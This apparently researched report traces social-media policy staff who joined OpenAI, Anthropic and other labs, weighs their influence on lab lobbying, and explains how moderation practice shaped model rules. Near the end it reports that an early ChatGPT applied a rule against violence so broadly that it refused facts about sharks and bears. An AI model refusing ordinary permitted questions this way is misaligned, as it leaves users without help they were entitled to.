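# Social-media policy staff who moved to frontier AI labs

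## Who moved from social-media policy jobs to AI labs?

Social-media companies employ staff to write rules on what users may post, catch people who abuse the service and deal with governments. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now employ staff for much the same purposes, and since 2021 some people have moved from social-media companies to these labs. Most of the documented moves were from Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Other people came from YouTube, Google, TikTok or Twitter (now X). Some people joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or two smaller developers, Mistral and Stability AI.

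### The kinds of job

Public policy staff meet government officials, lobby on bills and set out what the company wants from the law. OpenAI calls its public policy department global affairs.

Trust and safety staff write and enforce rules against misuse of a product. Anthropic calls its trust and safety team Safeguards. The company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team of policy and enforcement specialists, engineers, data scientists and threat-intelligence analysts.

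Product policy staff write the rules for what customers may do with a product. OpenAI's job advertisement *Product Policy, Cyber Policy Manager* says the Product Policy team handles these rules from drafting to enforcement, across ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the interface through which other businesses use its models. Facebook's content-policy writers did the equivalent for posts. Model policy staff decide how the AI model itself should answer, which has no close equivalent at a social-media company, where moderators judge what users have written. OpenAI's advertisement *Model Policy Manager* describes staff who keep revising categories of behaviour in the light of data and define the tests that models must pass.

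Threat investigators look for organised abuse. Much of their work concerns influence operations, which are covert, coordinated attempts to sway public debate, often with fake accounts. Anthropic has advertised for an investigator to detect and disrupt the use of its models for such operations. An apparent copy of the advertisement on the job site Talanto lists experience with influence operations or platform integrity at a major tech platform as an advantage.

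In this report, a social-media policy veteran is someone who held a public-policy, content-policy, trust-and-safety or threat-investigation job at a social-media company before joining an AI lab. Because Google does much more than run YouTube, a Google policy job counts only if it covered YouTube or content rules. The definition excludes X staff who came under Elon Musk's AI company xAI when the two businesses merged in 2025, and Google employees who transfer to Google DeepMind and so stay with the same parent company. These moves provide little evidence about whom a lab chooses to recruit.

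### The moves on record

Anna Makanju made the earliest known move into a lab's government work. According to Stanford Law School's *Anna Makanju*, she worked on election interference and content regulation at Facebook from 2018, and three years later was head of public policy at OpenAI. She no longer works for the company, and in April 2026 was due to join its nonprofit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, to lead work with charities and civil society. Business Today (2026) reported that appointment under the name Anna Adeola.

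James Hairston spent a decade at Meta, where he led policy on virtual and augmented reality, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Jaimes Hairston*. By 2023 he was OpenAI's head of international policy. He meets this report's definition, though policy on virtual and augmented reality is not closely related to content rules.

Pragya Misra is a more borderline case. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI recruited her in April 2024 as its first employee in India, to lead public policy and partnerships. She came from the caller-identification company Truecaller and had earlier worked at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Pragya Misra* says she managed policy at WhatsApp during misinformation crises, while exchange4media's *Pragya Misra promoted to Head of Strategy & Global Affairs, India* gives her title there as communications manager. Both could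 well be true, since she was WhatsApp's first employee in India.

The most recent hire is Caulder Harvill-Childs, who managed public policy for Meta and joined OpenAI in September 2026 to run state-level policy across the US Southeast. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* names two others hired in the same round, neither from a social-media company. Jessica Schumer had led Amazon's policy work in New York, and Thomas MacLellan had a long career in cybersecurity.

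Dave Willner has the longest history among the people who write rules. He drafted Facebook's first systematic content policies and later became OpenAI's first head of trust and safety. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Dave Willner*, he left Facebook in 2013 and worked at Airbnb from 2015 to 2021 before starting at OpenAI as a consultant. He left OpenAI in July 2023, according to a report by The Verge that survives in a copy on TechYes. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists him as a co-founder of Zentropi, which makes a small language model for classifying content.

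According to Stanford Law School's page *Josh Lawson*, Lawson was Meta's head of electoral and emerging risk, then director of AI and democracy at the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, before he took up product policy at OpenAI. The Atlantic Council's *Josh Lawson* gives his more recent title as head of civic and strategic risk. John Buckley joined OpenAI in 2026 to lead child-safety policy. According to People Matters, he had worked at Google, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and then at the toy company LEGO as head of child rights and safety.

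Ryan Beiermeister worked at Meta and the data-analysis company Palantir before becoming OpenAI's vice president of product policy. Her role at Meta is undocumented, so this report includes her only provisionally. LatestLY reported that OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She denies the accusation.

Two people came to OpenAI from Meta's work on elections and covert campaigns. Ben Nimmo, formerly Meta's global lead of threat intelligence, started in February 2024, according to a Washington Post profile carried in the Sun Journal, and OpenAI still listed him as principal investigator in June 2026. Becky Waite led Meta's efforts for the 2022 US elections and then became OpenAI's head of global response. Aspen Digital's *Becky Waite*, the source for her, is undated, so her current post is unconfirmed. Nimmo's colleague Albert Zhang, who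 investigates misuse by Chinese actors, came from a think tank, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

Anthropic has fewer. Four veterans have a documented job there, against ten at OpenAI, and none of the four is known to have come from Meta. Three of them worked on rules for the use of Claude:

- Alex Sanderford built TikTok's integrity and authenticity policy team from nothing and became Anthropic's head of trust and safety policy and enforcement, according to Aspen Digital's *Alex Sanderford*.
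- Colleen Mearn led policy and enforcement at YouTube on subjects including medical misinformation, then ran trust and safety operations at the audio app Clubhouse. Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy's *Colleen Reding Mearn* describes her as head of Safeguards enforcement and operations.
- Ryn Linthicum led TikTok's global policy team on mental health. At Anthropic they head user well-being policy, which takes in child safety and adult content, as the ASU+GSV Summit's *Ryn Linthicum* sets out.

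The fourth, Amlan Mohanty, deals with government. He ran Google's public policy in India, including content regulation, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Amlan Mohanty*. CIO Insider's *Anthropic Appoints Amlan Mohanty as India Policy Head* (2026) reports that he took charge of Anthropic's Indian policy work in April 2026.

At least two people from Twitter later joined smaller labs. Audrey Herblin-Stoop was its head of public policy for France and Russia. According to the OECD's profile, *Audrey Herblin-Stoop*, she has been at Mistral since February 2024, after two years at the betting company Betclic. Ella Irwin took over trust and safety at Twitter in November 2022, just after Musk bought the company, and resigned the following June, according to Silicon Republic's *Twitter head of trust and safety Ella Irwin reportedly resigns* (2023). Stability AI announced her next job in *Introducing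 Our New SVP of Integrity, Ella Irwin*. Best of AI's *X's former head of trust and safety Ella Irwin joins Stability AI* (2024), which summarises NBC News, dates the move to January 2024. The Org's *Ella Irwin*, an entry on an organisation-chart site and a weak source, says she then moved to Meta's AI lab.

| Person | Social-media job | AI-lab job | Present or last known position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
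| Anna Makanju | Facebook: election and content-regulation policy, from 2018 | OpenAI: head of public policy, from about 2021; later two vice-president posts | OpenAI Foundation, from April 2026 | Stanford Law School; OpenAI Foundation |
| Dave Willner | Facebook: head of content policy; at the company 2008–2013 | OpenAI: first head of trust and safety, to July 2023 | Co-founder, Zentropi | Institute for Security and Technology; Berkman Klein Center |
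| James Hairston | Meta: virtual-reality policy | OpenAI: head of international policy, by 2023 | Unconfirmed since 2023 | Internet Governance Forum |
| Ben Nimmo | Meta: global lead of threat intelligence | OpenAI: principal investigator, from February 2024 | In post, June 2026 | Sun Journal; OpenAI |
| Pragya Misra | WhatsApp: communications and policy, India | OpenAI: India policy lead, from April 2024 | Promoted to head of strategy and global affairs, India | Fortune; exchange4media |
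| Becky Waite | Meta: civic policy, 2022 US elections | OpenAI: head of global response | Unconfirmed | Aspen Digital |
| Josh Lawson | Meta: head of electoral and emerging risk | OpenAI: product policy | Head of civic and strategic risk, 2025–2026 | Stanford Law School; Atlantic Council |
| Ryan Beiermeister | Meta: job undocumented | OpenAI: vice president of product policy | Dismissed January 2026 | LatestLY |
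| John Buckley | Google, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram: child safety | OpenAI: child-safety policy lead, from 2026 | As appointed | People Matters |
| Caulder Harvill-Childs | Meta: public policy manager | OpenAI: state policy, US Southeast, from September 2026 | As appointed | Axios |
| Alex Sanderford | TikTok: integrity and authenticity policy | Anthropic: head of trust and safety policy and enforcement | Unconfirmed | Aspen Digital |
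| Colleen Mearn | YouTube: policy and enforcement | Anthropic: head of Safeguards enforcement and operations | Same, in an undated profile | McCourt School of Public Policy |
| Ryn Linthicum | TikTok: mental-health policy | Anthropic: head of user well-being policy | Same, in an undated profile | ASU+GSV Summit |
| Amlan Mohanty | Google: India public policy, 2018–2022 | Anthropic: India policy lead, from April 2026 | As appointed | Carnegie Endowment; CIO Insider |
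| Audrey Herblin-Stoop | Twitter: public policy, France and Russia, 2015–2022 | Mistral: public affairs and communication, from February 2024 | Senior vice president | *Audrey Herblin-Stoop* |
| Ella Irwin | Twitter: head of trust and safety, 2022–2023 | Stability AI: senior vice president of integrity, from January 2024 | Meta Superintelligence Labs, on weak evidence | Silicon Republic; The Org |

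This list omits some plausible names. Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's Model Policy team and then left for Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, but no earlier job at Facebook is documented. Sandro Gianella, who leads OpenAI's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia, worked on technology regulation at Google, but nothing ties that job to content or YouTube. Between Google and OpenAI, he built the policy team at the payments company Stripe, according to AIDAQ's *Sandro Gianella*. Ashley Zlatinov, who leads product public policy at Anthropic, also worked at Google, but nothing ties her work there to content or YouTube either. It was on health AI and generative AI, according to IAPP's *Ashley Zlatinov*.

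These people had also worked outside social media. Makanju had worked at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, Mearn had been an FBI intelligence analyst, and Lawson had been North Carolina's chief state elections counsel. Sanderford had spent ten years in national security and seven in the tech industry. Lab practices that seem to come from Facebook or TikTok may instead have come from government.

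### How many former Meta staff work at OpenAI?

The sixteen names drawn from public biographies are an incomplete list. The only broad figure comes from The Information, which searched LinkedIn in late 2025 and found about 630 people who listed OpenAI as their current employer and Meta as a past one. It put this at about 20% of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees. The group has its own channel on OpenAI's internal chat system.

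The count of 630 covers every kind of job, including engineering and sales, and doesn't show how many of these people ever worked on policy. Two of the most prominent people to make the move, Fidji Simo and Sandhya Devanathan, are not policy veterans. OpenAI hired Simo in May 2025 as its chief executive of applications. She had spent ten years at Facebook, where she rose to run the Facebook app (Fortune, 2025). Devanathan left Meta to lead OpenAI's business in Southeast Asia and Australia, a post that combines consumer growth and corporate sales with some dealings with regulators, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hires Meta's Sandhya Devanathan to lead Southeast Asia and Australia*.

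The percentage is also rough, because it divides the number of people with a particular LinkedIn history by the company's total headcount, and not everyone keeps their profile up to date. There is no comparable figure for former Google or Microsoft staff. Meta is one of the largest technology employers in the San Francisco area, so any fast-growing company there would probably hire many of its former employees.

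### The heads of policy came from elsewhere

Makanju, a Facebook veteran, once led OpenAI's government work, but the senior people who have joined since have different backgrounds. Chris Lehane, the company's top lobbyist, worked in the Clinton White House and was policy chief at Airbnb, according to Mathew's *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy*. Ann O'Leary became vice president of global policy in January 2026. She had been chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and then a partner at a law firm that had OpenAI as a client, according to Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026). Dean Ball, who did much of the writing of the AI Action Plan for the Trump administration, joined OpenAI in July 2026 to run its new Strategic Futures team, The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump's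 AI-policy architect* (2026) reported.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, was its head of policy in early 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*. Later that year, Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar had been a California Supreme Court justice and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and had sat since January on the trust that helps govern Anthropic. David Masters, the company's head of policy for Australia and New Zealand, came from the software firm Atlassian and had earlier worked for Microsoft, according to How's *Anthropic appoints former Atlassian exec David Masters as ANZ head of policy*.

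Former social-media staff are therefore easier to find on the teams that write rules and investigate abuse, and in regional lobbying jobs, than in the top government-affairs jobs at either company.

### Why they moved

Few of the sixteen have publicly explained why they moved. Makanju told Stanford Law School that she turned to the tech industry after the change of administration in 2017 because she wanted work that would still have an impact, and that she expects AI to transform everyone's life within a decade. Inshorts' *Anthropic hires tech lawyer Amlan Mohanty to lead policy in India* quotes Mohanty as saying he respected Anthropic's "safety-first approach". Simo, who is outside the policy group, said her former employer, Meta, had done badly at "anticipating the risks that our products would create in society".

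Meanwhile, their old field was shrinking. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?*, written in mid-2025, describes repeated layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft and the withdrawal of rules against hate speech and propaganda. It places the peak of the industry's investment in content moderation between Donald Trump's election in 2016 and the start of Joe Biden's presidency. It attributes the decline partly to Musk, who dismantled moderation at Twitter, to Mark Zuckerberg, who followed more cautiously at Meta, and to Republicans in Congress, who attacked the companies for having discussed content removals with the Biden administration. Platformer also blames the European Union's Digital Services Act, which obliges platforms to assess and reduce risks, for turning an idealistic profession into a compliance department. Fortune's *Elon Musk's X names new head of safety* (2024)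 reported that X went nine months without a head of safety after Irwin resigned.

The layoffs may have pushed some people towards AI. Platformer found trust-and-safety workers who had quit in protest, although others said their daily work had hardly changed. But the dates fit only part of the group. Makanju joined OpenAI about two years before the mass layoffs of 2023. Willner had left Facebook a decade before them, and Herblin-Stoop left Twitter in January 2022, months before Musk bought it. At least six of the sixteen had moved to an employer outside social media before a lab hired them.

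Fortune linked Misra's appointment to OpenAI's wish for favourable rules in India. The country was about to elect the government that would write those rules. People Matters linked Buckley's appointment to the millions of children and teenagers who had begun using generative AI.

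## Did lobbying experience shape what AI labs ask of governments?

Anna Makanju is the only social-media policy veteran known to have run all government work at OpenAI or Anthropic, so her career is the best place to look for an effect of lobbying experience on what labs ask for. She worked at Facebook when it asked governments to regulate online content, and she led public policy at OpenAI when it asked them to license powerful AI models. The two requests have things in common, but there is little sign that she brought the shared ideas from Facebook to OpenAI, and OpenAI's requests became more like Facebook's after she lost the job.

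### Makanju's career in policy

Makanju spent eight years in the Obama administration, working mainly on Russia, Europe and NATO, and advised then Vice President Joe Biden on matters such as the war in Ukraine. She then joined SpaceX, where, according to Stanford Law School, she worked on widening access to the Starlink satellite internet service. Facebook was her next employer. *About Anna Makanju*, from the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships, lists two posts there: public policy manager for global elections, and global policy manager for content regulation.

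Makanju joined OpenAI in September 2021, according to BusinessDay, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. By June 2023 she led a team of five, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met at least 100 members of Congress, in addition to a 17-city tour abroad, according to the New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). The night before he testified to the Senate in May 2023, he demonstrated ChatGPT to 60 House members over dinner. Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile of Makanju's successor, gives Makanju most of the credit for this campaign and says she sat behind Altman at the hearing. BusinessDay calls her pivotal in making Altman the industry's ambassador, but the article is an admiring profile and gives no examples.

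Makanju's published remarks are mostly about talking to governments early. She told The New York Times that OpenAI didn't want a repeat of "previous technological revolutions", and that Altman had long thought it better to engage with regulators at the start. She cited the company's 2018 mission statement, whose promise to put safety first implied, in her view, a role for regulators. That statement came out three years before she joined, and Altman had written as early as 2015 that governments should regulate the most powerful AI, so OpenAI's stated willingness to accept regulation predates her. She later told Stanford Law School that nobody can assume AI's effects will all be good, and that "we have to craft the environment" to make them so.

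In August 2024 Chris Lehane replaced Makanju as head of OpenAI's policy work. A former employee told Lapowsky that the company had moved her to a less prominent role against her will. OpenAI declined to comment on personnel. Makanju became vice president of global impact. Taylor (2026) announced her move from that post to the OpenAI Foundation in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*.

### What Facebook asked for

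Facebook changed its position on regulation in March 2019, when Zuckerberg (2019), in *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet*, asked for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability (users' ability to take their data to another service). Meyer (2019), in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet*, called this a huge shift and attributed it to the EU's new privacy law and the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

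Zuckerberg suggested that outside bodies set content standards and measure companies against them, and that every major service publish quarterly figures on how well it removes harmful posts. He also wanted common standards for verifying who was behind a political advertisement, and one global privacy framework in place of rules that differ "significantly by country and state".

Eleven months later, the white paper *Charting a Way Forward* (Bickert, 2020) gave more detail on content, setting out three ways to regulate it. Governments could require companies to have procedures such as channels for complaints and appeals, and to publish enforcement data regularly. They could set performance targets, such as a ceiling on how often users see posts that break the rules. Or they could list kinds of legal speech that companies must remove.

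Bickert, who was Facebook's vice president of content policy, preferred the rules on procedures. She objected to targets because she thought companies would focus on meeting them. If the law gave a platform 24 hours to remove hate speech after a complaint, its moderators would work through complaints in order of arrival, and the platform might stop searching for worse posts that nobody had reported. She gave the example of a tool Facebook's engineers built, which found terrorist propaganda that had been on the site for years. Removing those posts raised the average time that removed propaganda had been online, so a legal limit on that average would have punished Facebook for building the tool.

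She also opposed making platforms liable as publishers, arguing that they are "intermediaries, not the speakers". She warned against laws that dictate the design of reporting buttons. Lawfare found the paper more constructive than Zuckerberg's earlier remarks but called the motive obvious, since the coming year looked critical for regulating online speech.

Neither Zuckerberg nor Bickert mentions Makanju. She was at Facebook when both pieces came out, and her second job title matches the white paper's subject. She may well have worked on the paper, but this is a guess based on her career.

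### What OpenAI asked for, and what it opposed

At the May 2023 hearing, Altman proposed a federal agency that would license and audit the most capable models and could revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. He also supported a senator's idea of risk labels for AI products, like nutrition labels on food.

This went well beyond Facebook's request, because an agency with licensing power can stop a company from offering its product at all. The closest equivalent in Bickert's paper is a certificate for companies whose complaint procedures work well enough.

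OpenAI was less keen on a law that was actually on the table. The EU's AI Act puts heavy duties on "high risk" systems, including traceability and human oversight. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom-of-information requests to obtain records of what the company had told European officials. Three OpenAI staff met the European Commission in June 2022 and worried aloud that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high risk. In September the company followed up with a seven-page paper. OpenAI argued in it that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT's model, was not high risk "by itself", though customers could put it to high-risk uses. It asked officials to:

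- drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work
- exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person would then check
- let developers make urgent safety updates without waiting for a new official assessment.

The European Parliament left the amendment out of the text it approved in June 2023, before a last round of negotiations. That text put lighter duties on "foundation models", the large models on which other products run. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments, and that the draft had changed a great deal since. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI influenced the result.

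Makanju headed public policy throughout this period. Perrigo names neither her nor the three people who went to the Commission. She had a visible part in OpenAI's campaign for licensing, but her only documented link to Facebook's request is that she worked in the relevant department there.

Facebook and OpenAI most resembled each other in whom they thought the law should hold responsible. Facebook held users responsible for the harmful posts they wrote, and OpenAI wanted the "high risk" label to depend on what customers do with a model. Both cited their existing safeguards as a reason for lighter rules. A Facebook veteran would have known this argument well, but so would people at Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and made much the same case in Brussels. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told The New York Times that he and Altman commented on drafts of each other's memos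 and blog posts.

### From licensing to reverse federalism

Altman later dropped the licensing idea. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he warned against rules that would slow American AI down. Fortune (2025) described this testimony as far different from his first appearance, and *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) also described a notable shift towards a hands-off approach. By then, Makanju had been out of the top policy job for about nine months.

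In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models, which the governor vetoed. The company told Lapowsky that it had taken this position before Lehane formally took charge of policy. But Lehane had been at OpenAI in another role since early that year, so the decision can't safely be credited to either him or Makanju.

OpenAI (2026) set out its current requests in a policy agenda published in June. It backs three state laws or bills on frontier models: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. It describes them as requiring developers to report publicly on their tests for catastrophic risks and on safety incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and holding developers accountable for failing in their duties. OpenAI also wants a federal law requiring the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test the most capable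 models. It wants that law, once enacted, to override state laws on the same risks (preemption).

Lehane calls the route to this goal "reverse federalism". Congress has struggled to pass technology laws, so OpenAI encourages large states to pass laws that closely resemble each other. Together these act as a national standard, because few developers can ignore California and New York. Semafor reported the same plan, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) adds the last step, a federal framework that builds on the consensus among the states.

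Axios judges that OpenAI has influenced the transparency laws in New York and California. The clearer example is New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act until it was substantially similar to California's SB 53. Lehane praised her for harmonising the two, but Lapowsky doesn't trace the wording to OpenAI. Lehane also said that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that supported the bill, wrote that he laughed out loud when he read this. OpenAI had subpoenaed his communications about the bill as part of a lawsuit over the company's restructuring. OpenAI's chief of strategy called such subpoenas routine in litigation.

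OpenAI's 2026 agenda seems closer to Bickert's white paper than licensing was. OpenAI now favours procedures, public reporting and uniform rules, as Facebook did. It also supports disclosure rules for AI-generated political advertising, similar to those Zuckerberg wanted for political advertising in general. The main differences are the compulsory government tests and the request for independent audits of how companies protect teenagers. If Makanju had brought Facebook's approach with her, the resemblance should have been strongest while she was in charge. Instead, it grew after Lehane took over, and his published profiles mention no role at a social-media company.

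Caulder Harvill-Childs left Meta to work on state policy in the Southeast for OpenAI, a job that fits this strategy closely. Harvill-Childs had also worked for Jon Burns, the Republican speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives, and OpenAI recruited Jessica Schumer, who has Democratic ties, for the same work in the Northeast. A lobbyist who knows the Georgia legislature would be useful to OpenAI even without experience at Meta. The strategy was also in place before OpenAI hired Harvill-Childs, who can at most have helped to carry it out.

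### Other explanations

Makanju's government experience explains her own part at least as well as her time at Facebook does. She had spent eight years in government and about three at Facebook. The people who praised her to Lapowsky were former officials. One from the Biden administration called her "a straight shooter", and one from the Obama administration said she was trying to get OpenAI an audience and have people see it as constructive. A former White House adviser can do both without having worked in social media.

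OpenAI may have learned from Facebook what to avoid. The New York Times wrote that Altman was trying to avoid the pitfalls that had made social-media companies a constant target in Congress. Zuckerberg had testified only after threats of subpoenas, while Altman was eager to testify. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours AI regulation, contrasted Altman's friendly hearing with the clashes over Facebook and Google, and credited his private dinners with lawmakers for the friendly reception. Makanju had seen the trouble from inside Facebook, and that probably affected her advice. But the social-media hearings were televised, so OpenAI's leaders could have drawn the same lesson without her.

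Commercial interest explains more of the facts than either. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, pointed out that licensing and testing could favour established companies such as OpenAI. A company ahead of its rivals can tolerate a licensing requirement, while a "high risk" label on its main product would cost it money immediately. That explains why OpenAI asked for licensing and resisted the label within a year. It explains the retreat from licensing less well, since OpenAI was still an established company in 2025. The change of government in Washington probably contributed to that retreat.

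### Agreement on open-weight models

Anthropic is a rough comparison for OpenAI, because none of Anthropic's known social-media policy veterans came from Meta, and the only one who deals with governments works on India. If Facebook experience had shaped what OpenAI asks of governments, the two labs' requests should differ.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree on one much-disputed question. In July 2026 both were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that once developers release a model's weights, they can no longer cut off a user or update the safeguards. Anthropic has also supported state transparency bills while calling for a federal standard, as Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) reported. OpenAI's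 position is similar.

This is weak evidence that background has no effect. Both labs make most of their money from closed models, so both gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones, and that shared interest could hide any influence of staff background. Their leaders may also believe the safety argument. By 2026, the head of policy at each lab came from outside social media, so comparing the labs no longer meant comparing a Facebook veteran with someone from another field. The labs also do not fully agree. OpenAI has released an open model of its own, and its spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness".

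Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed different versions of a frontier-safety bill in Massachusetts. The version Anthropic endorsed required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with published findings, and let the state attorney general sue developers. The version OpenAI endorsed some weeks later lacked those provisions. OpenAI may have resisted the stricter version because it wants every state to pass nearly the same law. Its choice could also reflect Facebook's old preference for reporting over penalties, but that explanation is less straightforward.

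### The charge of repeating social media's lobbying

By mid-2023, critics had begun comparing OpenAI with older technology companies. Chander said it was acting "like many Big Tech companies" in presenting its financial interest as public benefit. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now complained to Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, then refused when someone proposed making those measures the legal minimum. *OpenAI's Altman embarks on global charm offensive with AI regulators* (Newman, Miller and Hughes, 2023) reported that some sceptical politicians saw Altman's tour as a smokescreen to draw attention away from present harms. In 2026, Amba Kak, a co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said of the whole industry that public fear of AI had made it impossible to oppose every rule, so the companies put themselves "in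 the driver's seat".

The charge describes the tactics fairly, but Lapowsky's sources trace OpenAI's more aggressive methods to Lehane's campaigns for Airbnb and the cryptocurrency industry, not to Facebook. Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI rules, was modeled on the crypto industry's fund and had Lehane's input. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised the fund $50 million, but he withdrew his support after a backlash, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*.

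OpenAI replied in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that a company building this technology has a duty to be open about its positions and how it argues for them, and that no single company should decide AI's future. A spokesperson told Lapowsky that Lehane thinks pointing out problems isn't enough, and that OpenAI must bring solutions too. Anthropic defends its own lobbying by arguing that transparency laws are a first step, because they let policymakers and the public see how developers build their systems.

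SB 1047 is the hardest case for OpenAI. A critic writing in Tech Policy Press compared the vetoed bill with an industrial policy OpenAI published in 2026 and found audits, incident reporting and wider public access to AI in both. The critic allowed for a sympathetic reading, that OpenAI had objected mainly to a state making the rules, but that became harder to accept once OpenAI began asking states to make them. OpenAI's June 2026 agenda offers a general answer, a principle called adaptability, under which the company will "update our positions as we learn more". That principle is broad enough that it would excuse both the return to SB 1047's ideas and the retreat from licensing equally well.

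## What did content moderators bring to the rules for AI models?

Social-media experience influenced the rules for AI models more clearly than it influenced lobbying, mostly because of Dave Willner, who wrote rules for Facebook before he ran trust and safety at OpenAI. He held that job for a year and a half, according to The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI’s trust and safety head steps down*, so he was in charge when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In March 2024, eight months after stepping down, he gave a talk at Harvard on what the two jobs have in common.

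### Sorting is harder than choosing values

In that talk, *moderating AI and moderating with AI*, Willner (2024) argued that content moderation fails mainly because nobody is good at sorting huge numbers of posts consistently into allowed and not allowed. For example, he thought it was easy to decide whether Facebook should permit breastfeeding photos, but hard to get moderators to tell those photos consistently from other nudity. He said the public misunderstands why moderation fails. Critics usually blame the companies' values and say that they don't care or won't spend the money, which Willner allowed might be true.

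He attributed much of this to human limits. A policy can't be longer than five or six pages, because moderators making a thousand decisions a day can't use a longer one. They read the rules, form a rough idea of them and work from that. Many soon leave. Workers on Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety teams stayed about nine months on average. People also understand the same words differently. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules ended with an instruction to remove anything else sexually explicit, and a moderator began deleting photos of people kissing and holding hands. Older automated filters have the same faults, because engineers train them to predict what a human moderator would have decided.

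Willner said that AI labs inherit this problem. They shape a chatbot's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, in which people or another model judge sample answers and training pushes the chatbot towards the preferred ones. If the judges sort answers badly, the chatbot learns the wrong lesson. OpenAI had taught an early ChatGPT not to help with violence or describe it graphically. Hardly anyone would object to the value behind that rule, but ChatGPT applied it so widely that it wouldn't give users facts about sharks or discuss bears.

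The instructions for judging a model's answers can look a lot like a moderation manual. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a 2024 paper by OpenAI researchers, gives a simplified example for requests that a model should refuse outright. A short apology and a statement that the model can't help earn 7 points. Each fault, such as a judgemental tone, takes off a point, and a refusal that contains forbidden material gets 1. According to the paper, researchers have to make such instructions specific enough for different annotators to reach the same judgement. The paper's method turns the rules into an automatic score, which training combines with a separate score for helpfulness.

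Unlike a moderator, a chatbot can give a partial answer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes "safe completions", a training method introduced with GPT-5 that teaches the model to give a partial or general answer where a detailed one could be unsafe. The model no longer has to either answer a question about shark attacks in full or refuse it.

### How a model applies a written policy

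Willner's remedy was to have a language model read the rules and do the sorting. He said that OpenAI's staff got access to GPT-4 in August 2022, months before its release, and that moderation was one of the first things they tried. The company published the method a year later in OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023). Lilian Weng, Vik Goel and Andrea Vallone wrote the post, which thanks Willner among others. The method works like this:

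1. Policy experts write a rule and use it to label a small set of examples.
2. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts look at the disagreements and ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, which often exposes unclear wording.
4. They revise the rule and return to step 2, until they are satisfied with it.

OpenAI said this cut the time needed to revise a policy from months to hours. Engineers can then use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller, cheaper model for everyday use.

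In an invented example, a company runs a science chatbot for schools, and its first rule is "Block any description of violence." An expert labels four questions, and the model then labels them under that rule and under a revised one.

| Question | Expert | Model, first rule | Model, revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do great white sharks kill seals? | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Describe a stabbing in as much gory detail as you can. | Block | Block | Block |
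| How many soldiers died at Gettysburg? | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| How can I train my dog to attack my neighbour? | Block | Allow | Block |

In the model's explanation, an answer about sharks would describe killing, while the question about the dog is a request for training advice, not a description. Both readings fit the rule as written. The expert changes it to "Block gory descriptions of people being hurt, and any help with hurting someone. Allow facts about animals and history." Agreement rises from two out of four to four out of four. That doesn't make the rule a good one, because a question about how bears kill hikers could fall under either the ban on gore or the exception for animals. To settle that case, the expert would have to decide what the rule is for.

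OpenAI gave a similar example. According to Search Engine Journal, a human reviewer had labelled an item as promoting non-violent harm, but GPT-4 classified it as not breaching the policy.

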